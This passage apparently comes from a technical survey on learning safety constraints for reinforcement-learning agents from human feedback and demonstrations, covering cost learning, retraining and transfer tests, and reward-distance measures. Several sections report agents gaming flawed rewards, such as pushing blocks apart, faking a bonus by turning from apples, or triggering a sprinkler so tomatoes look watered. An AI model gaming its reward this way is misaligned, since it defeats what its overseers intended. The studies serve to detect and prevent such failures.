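*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) repeated the experiment with feedback from human contractors. The agent sees camera images of an arena with three apples, one behind a gate, and has to eat as many as it can. In one version the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge is a violation. The experimenters told the contractors about this rule, so the test shows whether people can teach a known rule through feedback, but not whether they would think of a rule that nobody had mentioned.

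Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall, which provided about 10 million frames for the environment model. Contractors spent another 10 hours giving feedback on 700 generated clips by drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve was supposed to rise as the agent approached an apple and drop to its minimum as soon as the agent came close to the edge. An agent trained on these curves alone would stand next to an apple forever, so Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus for eating it.

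The researchers compared ReQueST with a conventional agent that had a hand-written reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for each fall. Even in its best case, the conventional agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay away from the edge. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all by contractors who were exploring. The finished ReQueST agent seldom fell, but it ate only two apples on average, while the conventional agent ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half its episodes.

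When Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory with a fall from the data and repeated the procedure, the agent was about as safe as before. The labeller doesn't need to see a fall, because being near the edge already looks dangerous. That wouldn't work for every hazard, and they give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there is almost no intermediate state between a safe grip and a broken cup.

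In a second version of the arena, the conventional agent's reward depends on the distance between two blocks, and touching the blocks is a violation. That agent pushed the blocks apart to get a permanently high reward and collected hardly any apples. Only ReQueST could do the task, although its agent touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were harder to avoid.

Good events can also be missing from the clips. With the simpler good, neutral and unsafe labels from 2019, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten. The agent also sometimes got the hand-written bonus without eating an apple. The bonus was triggered when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears, and the agent could cause the same pattern by walking up to an apple and turning away.

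### Labels for whole episodes

Generating imagined behaviour requires a good model of the environment. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) avoid needing one by collecting labels on the agent's actual behaviour, so violations occur during training. They learn a cost function, while the hand-written task reward and the budget are known. A program with access to the true cost provides the labels.

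The labeller sees a segment of behaviour, which can be as long as a whole episode, and marks it as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. Every step in the segment then inherits that label. If a state and action appear $n_s$ times in safe segments and $n_u$ times in unsafe ones, the estimated probability that they are safe is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_u},$$

and they get a cost of 1 if this is below one half.

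On the example grid, every episode contains the start cell. If an untrained agent crosses the forbidden cell in 70% of episodes, the estimate for the start cell is 30%, so the method wrongly treats the start as unsafe. The error disappears once more than half of the labelled episodes are safe. The forbidden cell never appears in a safe episode, so its estimate is always 0%.

With enough correct labels, this method can overestimate the cost but never underestimate it. Chirra and colleagues prove that, in that case, an agent that stays within budget on the learned cost also stays within budget on the true cost. But this guarantee depends on the labeller, because if a person overlooks a brief violation more than half the time, the method may treat the step that caused it as safe.

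Chirra and colleagues suggest that overestimates of cost can also last, because an agent avoids regions where the cost is overestimated and so never collects the labels that would correct the error, whereas it keeps visiting regions where the cost is underestimated.

To save labels, the method selects only episodes that contain enough unfamiliar states. In seven tasks with a budget of zero, where one label covered a whole episode of 500 or 1,000 steps, it needed between about 650 and 4,200 labels, which people could feasibly provide. But in tasks with obstacles, collisions are so brief that Chirra and colleagues had every step labelled separately. The most demanding of these tasks used about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps, or 7.9 million labels. At one label per second, this would take a person almost 2,200 hours.

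The table gives results for seven of the tasks. The first four rows show the percentage of steps with a violation, and the last three show the mean cost per episode. Each value is followed by the task reward. Distribution matching uses the same kind of feedback, but it rewards behaviour that resembles safe episodes and does not learn a cost.

| Task | Learned cost | Distribution matching | Informed agent, best run |
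|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, circle | 1.9% / 36.4 | 11.4% / 36.2 | 0.4% / 45.3 |
| Car, circle | 0.5% / 9.4 | 6.2% / 5.2 | 0.8% / 14.3 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 0.06% / 2,113 | 59.4% / 3,032 | 0.4% / 2,787 |
| Swimmer | 0.01% / 16 | 92.8% / 87 | 3.9% / 23 |
| Simple robot, reach a goal (budget 40) | 35.1 / 24.7 | 30.6 / 1.6 | 34.2 / 26.2 |
| Car, reach a goal (budget 40) | 41.3 / 24.3 | 34.7 / 1.1 | 41.7 / 27.4 |
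| Simple robot, push a block (budget 35) | 30.5 / 2.7 | 22.9 / 0.2 | 26.1 / 6.0 |

In three of the first four tasks, agents with a learned cost had fewer violations than the informed agent but also earned less reward, as we would expect if the learned cost is too high. The gap in reward is probably smaller than it looks, because the table compares an average over six training runs with the informed agent's best run.

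The swimmer has the same position limit as in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, where agents with constraints learned from demonstrations broke the limit in 42% to 88% of episodes. A violation rate of 0.01% of steps means one violating step in every ten episodes of 1,000 steps, so at most about 10% of episodes can contain a violation. The set-ups differ in other ways, but examples of violations seem to be much more informative here than safe demonstrations alone.

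Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, also drop the assumption that the budget is known. Their labeller accepts or rejects an episode, or the first part of one, depending on whether its total cost has exceeded a hidden limit. The method learns a factor $q_t$ between 0 and 1 for each step, and the product of these factors is the predicted probability that the limit still holds:

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \prod_t q_t .$$

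A factor of 1 at a step leaves the probability unchanged, and a factor of 0.5 halves it. Chirra and colleagues had avoided such products because they become tiny over long episodes and make training unstable. Even if every factor is 0.99, the product over 1,000 steps is about 0.00004. Low and colleagues add the logarithms of the factors instead of multiplying the factors, and limit how small each factor can be.

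Low and colleagues require their agent to produce acceptable episodes at least 90% of the time. This requirement doesn't depend on how bad the rejected episodes are, which yes-or-no labels don't record. But it allows some policies that a limit on average cost would forbid. Suppose the limit is 1 per episode. If nine episodes have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 20, the agent meets the 90% requirement, although its average cost is 2. Low and colleagues report that their method satisfied constraints more reliably in 12 simulated tasks than a comparison method that also wasn't given the cost or the limit.

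### Comparisons and underestimated costs

People who compare two trajectories usually care about more than safety. Lin and Brown's proof that a learned reward ranks safe trajectories above unsafe ones requires the penalty for a violation to exceed $2L\,r_{\max}$, where $L$ is the length of a trajectory and $r_{\max}$ is the most that any user's own goals can add or subtract in one step. For 100 steps and a maximum of 1 point per step, the penalty would have to exceed 200. With a smaller penalty, some users might prefer a fast, unsafe trajectory to a slow, safe one. The learned reward also picks up preferences unrelated to safety. When one group of simulated users supplied ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward favoured that group's preferred speed as well as safe behaviour.

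Comparing episodes on safety alone removes this problem, but it still leaves the size of the costs open. Li and colleagues use two kinds of feedback, both simulated from a hand-written true cost: which of two episodes is safer, and whether each one is within the budget. The task reward is known, and the method learns the cost function and the limit together. It fixes the limit at a learned cost of 0 and treats each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary episode that lies exactly on the limit. If $\hat C$ is an episode's learned cost, the Bradley-Terry model then gives

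$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\hat C}} .$$

The agent must keep its average learned cost at or below 0. Suppose it has ten equally likely episodes and the true budget is an average cost of 20 per episode.

| Number of episodes | True cost | Learned cost | Learned cost with unsafe episodes raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 120 | 3 | 4 |
| **Average** | **25** | **−0.2** | **0.1** |
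| **Limit** | **20** | **0** | **0** |

The learned costs in the third column rank all the episodes correctly and put each one on the right side of the limit, but their average is below the limit while the true average is above it. Cascading accidents can cause this kind of underestimate because they give the true costs a heavy tail of rare, very bad episodes. Li and colleagues argue that the standard model tends to produce a roughly symmetric distribution instead.

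Their remedy, which they call a dead zone, changes the training loss for unsafe episodes from the first expression below to the second:

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\hat C}} \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad -\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C-\delta)}} .$$

With $\delta = 1$, an unsafe episode's learned cost must be 1 point higher to reach the same loss. If this raises the learned costs of all three unsafe episodes in the example by 1, the average becomes 0.1, which correctly puts the agent over the limit.

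Li and colleagues prove that the new loss gives unsafe episodes higher learned costs than the standard loss does, but higher costs aren't necessarily accurate. Suppose a different agent has seven episodes that truly cost 10 and three that cost 30, for a permitted average of 16. Raising the learned costs of the three unsafe episodes by 1 gives a learned average of −0.1, which is still allowed, but raising them by 2 gives 0.2, so the model would reject a safe agent.

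The right value of $\delta$ therefore depends on the task. Li and colleagues start with a fixed value and adjust it during training until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share. In the table above, both shares are already 30% before any correction, so this adjustment alone wouldn't reveal that the average is underestimated.

They tested the method on six simulated robot tasks. The first three have a speed limit, and the others involve obstacles. The table gives the true cost followed by the task reward, averaged over five training runs.

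| Task (budget) | Informed agent | Dead zone | Standard Bradley-Terry | Chirra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (5) | 4.8 / 2,619 | 4.7 / 2,367 | 5.6 / 2,494 | 3.3 / 2,084 |
| Walker (5) | 4.9 / 3,057 | 4.6 / 2,659 | 4.9 / 2,807 | 3.7 / 2,415 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5.0 / 5,876 | 4.9 / 5,247 | 5.9 / 5,948 | 4.1 / 4,816 |
| Reach a goal (20) | 20.7 / 23.5 | 18.5 / 23.4 | 27.0 / 24.3 | 8.2 / 5.8 |
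| Push an object (35) | 36.2 / 4.8 | 34.9 / 3.2 | 41.9 / 4.1 | 20.1 / 1.1 |
| Press buttons (40) | 38.3 / 9.0 | 37.5 / 8.7 | 50.8 / 9.0 | 4.3 / −2.0 |

The standard model exceeded the budget in five of the six tasks, by 20% to 35% in the three with obstacles. In the button task, its average learned cost was −0.5, so the agent appeared to be within the limit while its true cost was 50.8. The dead zone kept the average cost within budget in every task but usually reduced the reward somewhat. In the speed-limit tasks, the differences in cost between the two models were small compared with the variation between runs.

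Li and colleagues found that Chirra and colleagues' method was far too cautious in the tasks with obstacles, although it had earned nearly as much reward as an informed agent in Chirra and colleagues' own goal-reaching test. The amount of feedback probably explains much of the difference. Chirra and colleagues used millions of step labels, whereas Li and colleagues allowed each method 20,000 queries. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result to labels that covered long stretches of behaviour.

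A simpler remedy would be to give the standard model a stricter budget. Li and colleagues found that this lowered the true cost but gave a worse balance of reward and safety. The right margin would also be hard to choose in practice, since nobody would know the true cost.

The heavy tail may not explain the whole improvement. In the three tasks with obstacles, the dead zone brought the learned cost distribution much closer to the true one. But in a driving task with a blocked road, the two models' distributions were almost equally close to the true one, at distances of 6.0 for the standard model and 5.9 for the one with the dead zone, and the standard model's agent still exceeded the budget. Li and colleagues also had favourable data, because they collected the initial episodes with an agent trained on the true cost, which wouldn't be available if the rule were unknown.

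### Prediction accuracy and violations

In Li and colleagues' experiments, a cost model's accuracy on held-out labels was a poor predictor of what the agent did, although researchers often judge cost models by this measure.

| Cost model | Reach a goal: accuracy | True cost (budget 20) | Press buttons: accuracy | True cost (budget 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chirra and colleagues | 83% | 8.2 | 73% | 4.3 |
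| Standard Bradley-Terry | 85% | 27.0 | 82% | 50.8 |
| Dead zone | 87% | 18.5 | 80% | 37.5 |

In the goal task, two models had nearly the same accuracy, but one produced an agent that was too cautious and the other produced an agent that exceeded the budget. In the button task, the most accurate model produced the least safe agent. Accuracy measures how often a model is wrong, but not whether its mistakes make the agent too cautious or too bold, or how far the learned cost is from the true one.

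Rahtz and colleagues, working with human feedback, also found that their reward models' error on held-out curves correlated poorly with the agent's performance. One reason they give is that the clips came from random or optimised actions and didn't necessarily cover the states that the finished agent visited. Another is that people found it hard to judge distances consistently, and the hand-written bonus was sensitive to small differences in predicted reward. They chose the training settings by running agents in the real arena and seeing which did best, which they acknowledge wouldn't be possible for a real-world task.

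Labelling the finished agent's own episodes would solve the coverage problem. For a strict prohibition, that may be enough, because the share of episodes marked unsafe is the violation rate, apart from labelling mistakes and sampling error. For a budget, the labellers would also have to say how bad each violation was. In the ten-episode example, yes-or-no labels would correctly show that 30% of the episodes are unsafe, but the labels would be the same if the worst episode had cost 30 instead of 120, which would have put the agent within its budget.

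## Retraining and transfer tests

An agent that trains alongside its reward function can behave safely for reasons that aren't in the finished reward. Suppose that on the example grid, an early version of the learned reward puts a penalty of 20 on the forbidden cell. The agent settles on the long route, and from then on people compare only clips of that route. As these clips come to dominate the data, the penalty drifts down to 2, which is too small to discourage entering the cell. The short route is now worth 4 and the long route 2, but the agent has almost stopped trying the short route, so it keeps taking the long one and commits no violations.

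A retraining test would expose this. Experimenters freeze the learned reward, train a new agent on it from scratch and count its safety violations. The new agent would try both routes and take the short one.

Retraining on the same grid can't detect a penalty that is only just large enough. With a learned penalty of 5, the short route is worth 1 and the longer, safe route is worth 2, so every well-trained agent takes the safe route. A transfer test changes the task or the environment's dynamics. If a new wall lengthens the safe route from 8 steps to 12, that route is worth −2, and the learned penalty must exceed 8 to keep the agent out of the cell.

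| Learned penalty | Short route, learned return | Safe route of 8 steps (worth 2) | Safe route of 12 steps (worth −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | enters the cell | enters the cell |
| 5 | 1 | avoids it | enters the cell |
| 20 | −14 | avoids it | avoids it |

The agent takes a safe route of $n$ steps only if the penalty is above $n-4$. Experimenters can estimate the penalty from behaviour by lengthening the safe route until the agent stops taking it. If new agents take a safe route of 8 steps but not one of 10, the learned penalty is between 4 and 6. This works even when the reward is a neural network with no single number to inspect.

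### Retraining on the finished reward

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran retraining tests on rewards learned from comparisons. A program generated the comparisons from a hand-written true reward, using the Bradley-Terry model. One agent trained on the learned reward while the reward was still changing, and produced the clips for the next comparisons. McKinney and colleagues then froze the reward and trained new agents on it. They scored all the agents by true return and did not count safety violations, but a missing safety rule could go unnoticed in the same way.

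The experimenters first used the half-cheetah environment, where the true reward favoured running forwards and penalised effort. Each run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips. They varied only how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each setting they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each. With more training, the original agents did better but the retrained agents did worse, so judging the reward functions by the original agents would have meant choosing the worst setting for retraining.

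McKinney and colleagues suspect that the clips are the cause. An agent trained for 8 million steps soon runs well, so nearly all its clips show good running. With 1 million steps, the clips cover the whole range from bad to good. A new agent starts by moving at random, so a reward model trained on few comparisons of bad running gives it little guidance.

If this is right, a failed retraining test doesn't always mean that the reward favours the wrong behaviour. The reward may rank good running highest but give an untrained agent no way to learn it. As on the example grid, comparing the learned returns of the original and retrained agents would show which is the case.

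In the second environment, McKinney and colleagues computed the new agents' policies directly, so poor training cannot explain the results. A wall with a two-cell gap divides the 20-by-20 grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the true reward is for staying inside. The original agents mostly did so, and the comparisons therefore contained little information about the outside half. The reward network's values there were largely arbitrary, and some were higher than any value inside. Some of the new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

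Averaging the outputs of five networks removed these failures. Suppose the inside cells are worth 10, and one network wrongly gives an outside cell 30 while the other four give it 0. The outside cell's average is 6, which is less than 10, so the agent stays inside. Averaging wouldn't help if all five networks made the same mistake. The original agents performed about equally well with one network or five, so an evaluation without retraining would have missed the benefit.

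Safety rules seem especially vulnerable to this problem. The better an agent avoids a hazard during reward learning, the fewer clips show the hazard, so the data constrain the reward less in situations involving it.

Longer training did not always make retrained agents worse. It had no such effect in a simple 10-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner. McKinney and colleagues warn that what helped in these small experiments may not help in larger ones. Their main recommendation is that studies of reward learning include retraining tests. They argue that if a learned reward works only for the agent that trained alongside it, the method has really learned a policy. That may be enough for someone who needs only that agent, but not for someone who wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm.

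Rewards learned from demonstrations can fail in the same way. *EvIL* (2024) reports that new agents trained on the final reward from inverse reinforcement learning did badly on four simulated robots. The ant's return was negative, and the other three robots stopped improving at a mediocre level. Combining several reward networks and resetting the agent's policy during reward learning gave much better results, though retraining was still slow for the ant and the walker. Adding a separately optimised shaping term, an extra reward meant to speed up learning, helped further. The original reward therefore probably failed partly because it was hard to learn from.

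### Repaired rewards and longer training

Later work tested rewards that are only partly learned. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a flawed hand-written reward and learn a correction $g$ from simulated preferences:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{hand}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

Each preference is between a trajectory from the current agent and one from a reference policy, such as a policy trained to imitate a few human drivers. Suppose the hand-written reward on the example grid omits the forbidden cell, and a person prefers the long route. The learner could correct the ranking by adding reward to the long route or by subtracting it from the short one. The training loss discourages corrections to the preferred trajectory, so it favours subtraction. It also discourages corrections to pairs that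 the hand-written reward already ranks correctly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran retraining tests in three simulated tasks where the hand-written reward leads to harmful behaviour:

- In the traffic task, it rewards average speed, and the self-driving cars block a motorway entrance so that other vehicles can't join.
- In the pandemic task, it omits the political cost of lockdowns, and the agent keeps strict restrictions when infections are low.
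- In the glucose task, it puts the cost of treatment first, and the agent gives insulin in a way that sacrifices the patient's health.

In all three tasks, new agents trained on the repaired rewards came close to the best achievable true return, averaged over three random seeds. The experimenters then continued training for longer than they had when learning the correction. Performance stayed steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually declined in the glucose task.

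Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is practical, but it makes the length of training part of the specification, and a stronger algorithm may still reach the harmful behaviour within that many steps. The glucose reward would have passed a retraining test that stopped at the usual point, so longer training is worth testing too.

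A smaller experiment in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) also found that more training can hurt. The experimenters froze a learned reward model after an initial phase and kept training the same agent on it. In one grid, the agent was supposed to water tomatoes but could instead visit a sprinkler that made them all look watered. The observed return rose well above what was truly achievable, while true performance fell.

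All these scores are returns, so they don't show how often the agents broke a particular rule. Zhang and colleagues did measure violations. After learning a constraint from safe demonstrations, they used it to train a new policy, then counted the steps in each 1,000-step episode that violated a hidden, hand-written constraint. On each of five robot tasks, their method had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations across ten seeds than ICSDICE, an earlier offline method. On one walker task, another method had fewer violations than theirs but a much lower return.

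This test is milder than McKinney and colleagues' because the new policy learns from fixed data, after the learned constraint has filtered out the steps it forbids. An agent that explores on its own has more chances to find places where the constraint is wrong.

### New goals and new dynamics

Lindner and colleagues tested transfer by comparing their constraint learner, which allows mixtures of safe demonstrated behaviour, with inverse reinforcement learning and imitation. They ran each method in the original setting, with new goals and with new dynamics. The true constraints were hand-written and hidden from the learners.

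The first experiments used 100 random seeds and 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times on average. To change the dynamics, Lindner and colleagues learned from demonstrations in a grid where 20% of actions were random, and tested in one where every action worked as intended. They found the best policy for each learned reward or constraint by linear programming, which gives an exact solution, so poor training can't explain the violations.

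The constraint learner was safe in all three settings, and its reward approached that of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. The inverse reinforcement learning methods, which learned a reward or penalty from the demonstrations and added it to the new task's reward, caused many violations even in the original setting. One version was given the demonstrators' task rewards and had to learn only the penalty, but it was also unsafe. In a separate analysis of the original setting, the other two versions became safe with more demonstrations, but then earned less reward than they safely could have.

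Lindner and colleagues gave the imitation method the demonstrators' exact policies, which is an unrealistic advantage. For each new task, the method used whichever of these policies earned the most reward. It worked as well as the constraint learner in the original grid and with new goals, but became unsafe when the dynamics changed.

Suppose the budget allows an average of 0.4 visits to a cell per episode, and an agent that heads for the cell gets there 80% of the time. A demonstrator can then head for it in half of all episodes. If movement becomes fully reliable, an agent that copies the demonstrator averages 0.5 visits per episode, which is over budget. The constraint learner limits visits, so its agent heads for the cell in only 40% of episodes.

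The second set of experiments used a driving simulator with a four-way intersection and five random seeds. In the new-task test, the methods were trained on cars turning left or right and tested on driving straight. In the new-dynamics test, they were trained among very defensive drivers and tested among very aggressive ones.

Agents trained with inverse reinforcement learning earned decent rewards and usually avoided crashes, but they broke the speed limit and drove too close to other cars. Crashing lowers the task reward, so an agent has a reason to avoid it even if it has learned no safety rule. Speeding and following closely help with the task, so only the learned penalty discourages them. A test that counted only crashes would have made these agents look much safer than they were.

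Violations became much more frequent on the new task. Lindner and colleagues think the penalty was probably no longer the right size, as happens on the example grid when the detour grows to 12 steps. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits their proof that one penalty may not suit two tasks.

Imitation did best in the original driving setting, again because it had perfect copies of the demonstrators' policies. It did much worse than the constraint learner on the new task, since no demonstrator had driven straight on. It was also unsafe among aggressive drivers.

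The constraint learner remained safe throughout and earned high rewards with about 200 demonstrations. However, the search sometimes found no driving policy that satisfied the learned constraint. The car then used a default controller that stops before the intersection and stays there, with a return of zero. These runs lower the average violation rate without showing that the car can drive safely. Lindner and colleagues reported how often this happened and checked that every policy the search found was safe.

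The learner also had considerable help, because its only features recorded speeding, driving too close, colliding and leaving the road. It had to learn how much of each was acceptable, but not which events might be dangerous. "Safe" is also a fairly weak standard here, because the true limits allow collisions on up to 5% of steps and speeding on up to 20%.

The method's most important assumption is that every demonstrator is safe. This was true in the experiments because the demonstrations came from simulated drivers optimised under the true constraints. With real drivers, one unsafe demonstrator could extend the set of permitted policies beyond the true limits.

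### One constraint from several tasks

Kim and colleagues criticise this approach for making the agent replay earlier behaviour, which they expect to work poorly on new tasks. The driving experiment partly answers this criticism, since the car learned from demonstrations of turns how to go straight. This worked because a car can go straight with the same amounts of speeding and close driving as one that turns. The method would have had much more trouble if the features had described the route itself.

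Kim and colleagues' method requires the task rewards but learns a cost function that the agent can use with any reward. It adjusts the multiplier for each task separately, so the length of the detour on the example grid wouldn't matter. They point out that Lindner and colleagues' result about shared penalties therefore doesn't apply to their method.

Kim and colleagues tested the method with a simulated ant in a maze. The ant could walk through the walls, but the true constraint, which was hidden from the learner, assigned a cost of 1 to every step inside a wall. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal in the rightmost column, and the learner knew the hand-written reward for each task. Kim and colleagues published maps of the true and learned walls on a 10-by-10 grid, in which 64 cells are free. Every learned map included all the true walls, but most also marked some free cells as walls.

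| How the constraint was learned | False walls | Goals inside false walls |
|---|---|---|
| From one task | 15 | 7 of 10 |
| Separately from each task, then averaged | 16 | 6 of 10 |
| Separately from each task, taking the maximum | 33 | 10 of 10 |
| From all ten tasks together | 0 | 0 of 10 |

A constraint learned from a single task forbids much of the area that the task's expert had no reason to visit, so an agent that obeyed it would commit few violations but fail most of the tasks. Combining ten such constraints afterwards doesn't help, since each wrongly forbids its own set of cells. Learning from all the tasks together works because an expert's path in any one task shows that the cells on it are allowed.

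The learner had data from all ten tasks, so this experiment doesn't test an unseen one. For new tasks, Kim and colleagues rely on a proof that the agent's true cost will be close to the experts' on average if the new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones and the learner has seen enough old tasks. To choose among 1,000 candidate cost functions, with 95% confidence that each one's average is accurate to within 0.1 per step, their bound requires about 2,100 tasks, though fewer may be enough. Because the guarantee covers only the average, the agent could still be unsafe on an unusual task.

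### New robots and new objects

In an early transfer test, Anwar and colleagues learned a limit on position from a four-legged ant robot, then applied it to an ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point-shaped robot rewarded for moving in a circle. Only agents with their learned constraint performed as well as the experts.

Jang and colleagues do not assume that the task reward is known. They first learn an overall reward from demonstrations and then split it into a task reward and a remainder:

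$$r = r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{rule}}.$$

Researchers choose a family of possible task rewards in advance. The method looks for the reward in that family that explains as much of the expert's behaviour as possible, and treats the remainder as the constraint. In the tray-carrying task, the family includes only functions of the tray's position and the goal. These functions can't represent a preference for keeping the object upright, so that preference becomes part of the constraint. Separating the task reward from the constraint therefore depends largely on choosing a suitable family.

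For a new task, the agent gets a new reward and keeps the learned constraint, again with an adjustable multiplier. The limit is the highest learned cost of any step in the demonstrations, so every demonstrated step is acceptable, but one careless step could loosen the constraint for all later tasks.

Jang and colleagues trained their method on 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. They then ran 6,000 simulated cases with three types of object. Half of the cases used start and goal positions like those in the demonstrations, and half used random ones. Their method brought the object to the goal without a violation in up to 89.1% of cases, and its success rate was up to 72% higher than that of Anwar and colleagues' method, the next best.

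Several methods did about equally well with positions like those in the demonstrations, but all except Jang and colleagues' method got much worse with new objects. A test without transfer would have missed most of this difference. Jang and colleagues attribute the failures to constraints that still contained parts of the original task. They checked this in 100 simple reaching environments, where the constraint learned by their method was almost uncorrelated with the true task reward, while those learned by the other methods were strongly correlated.

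A real robot arm using the method learned from a bar-shaped object and then carried a T-shaped one without tilting it far. In another task, the arm moved a ball along a new curved wall. These trials show that the method can work outside a simulator, but they don't provide a violation rate.

A change in dynamics can affect a learned constraint differently depending on how engineers use the constraint. As Qadri and colleagues showed, a constraint learned from a car that needs 25 metres to stop forbids the states from which that car would inevitably crash. Suppose engineers use this constraint for a car with weaker brakes that needs 50 metres. If they train a new agent under the constraint, the agent can learn to brake earlier, because braking too late leads to a forbidden state. But if they only check whether each next step is allowed, the car may get within 30 metres of an obstacle at full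 speed, which is too close to stop. A transfer test should therefore use the constraint in the same way as the final system.

Other rules depend on the order of events, such as waiting until a traffic light turns green. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, learn these rules as logical formulas, for example "stay below this speed until you have passed that point". The task reward is known. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates candidate formulas and gives each one the score

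$$\text{share of earlier agents' trajectories that break it} \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every demonstration obeys it} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A new agent then trains under the best formula, and its trajectories help test the next candidates. The score also includes a penalty for long formulas, which discourages rules that merely describe the demonstrations in detail. A single demonstration that breaks the true rule gives that rule a score of zero, so the method depends on careful experts.

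Cho and colleagues report that, across four simulated tasks, their method produced fewer constraint violations than earlier constraint learners and earned task rewards close to the experts'. They also transferred a learned rule to a real robot that inserts a peg into a shallow hole while keeping the peg and hole in contact. The robot succeeded with a tilted hole that was absent from the demonstrations.

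## Comparing reward functions and questioning the agent

Retraining and transfer tests can take dozens of training runs, and each run covers only the environment it uses. Experimenters who planted the constraint know the true reward, so they can skip the training and compare the learned reward with the true one directly. They can also check how the learned reward responds to chosen inputs, or ask a trained agent a few well-chosen questions. None of these methods counts violations, so their value as safety tests depends on how well they predict the number of violations.

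### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Very different reward functions can produce the same behaviour, so subtracting one from another is a poor way to compare them. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does potential shaping. An example of shaping with $\gamma = 1$ is a learned reward that adds 5 points when the agent enters a cell and subtracts them when it leaves. Gleave and colleagues designed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that ignores both kinds of difference.

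The first step removes shaping. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ with action $a$, it replaces the reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are random states and actions from distributions that the experimenter chooses. The middle term in the brackets subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$. If shaping lowers the reward for every move out of $s$ by 5, it also lowers this average by 5, and the two changes cancel. The first term does the same for $s'$, and the last cancels what is left over.

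The second step takes a sample of moves from a coverage distribution, such as the moves of an agent that acts at random, and calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't affect the correlation, so differences in scale drop out. The last step turns the correlation into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}} .$$

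The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

EPIC can detect differences between rewards that don't affect behaviour in the current environment. Gleave and colleagues compared two hand-written rewards for a small grid, one of which had a "cliff" worth −4. Both rewards have the same best policy if every move works as intended, but if the agent can slip, the best policy for the cliff reward incurs a penalty of 1 to stay further from the edge. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, although a behavioural test without slipping would show no difference.

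Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits regret. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the best policies for the true reward $R_A$ and the learned reward $R_B$. The true return lost by following $\pi_B$ is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward. $K$ must be large enough that, at every time step, neither policy makes any move more than $K$ times as often as that move appears in the coverage distribution. The bound holds for any environment dynamics that satisfy this condition, including untested ones.

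In a maze where the agent must go around a wall to reach a goal, a learned reward's distance from the true reward predicted performance well. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from synthetic data generated with the true reward, and wrote a fifth, called Mirage, by hand. They measured the distances in the original maze, then trained new agents both there and in a maze with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

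| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
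| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The two rewards learned from demonstrations were far from the true reward, and new agents trained on them did badly in both mazes. The agents that had trained alongside these rewards still scored about −5 in the original maze, so without the distance, finding this failure would have required training new agents. However, the experiment covered only four learned rewards, none with a distance between 0.1 and 0.4, so it doesn't show how small the distance must be for new agents to do well.

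### Rare penalised states

The Mirage reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one state, where it is higher than at the goal. Random and expert agents almost never visit that state, so when rewards are compared on those agents' moves, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any learned reward does. Agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward.

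A reward with a missing safety rule can go undetected in the same way. On the example grid, the reward depends only on which cell the agent enters, and in that case EPIC's first step just subtracts a constant. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it has no penalty on the forbidden cell. If 10% of the sampled moves enter the goal and a share $q$ enter the forbidden cell, the correlation is

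$$\rho = \frac{9+20q}{3\sqrt{9+440q-400q^2}} .$$

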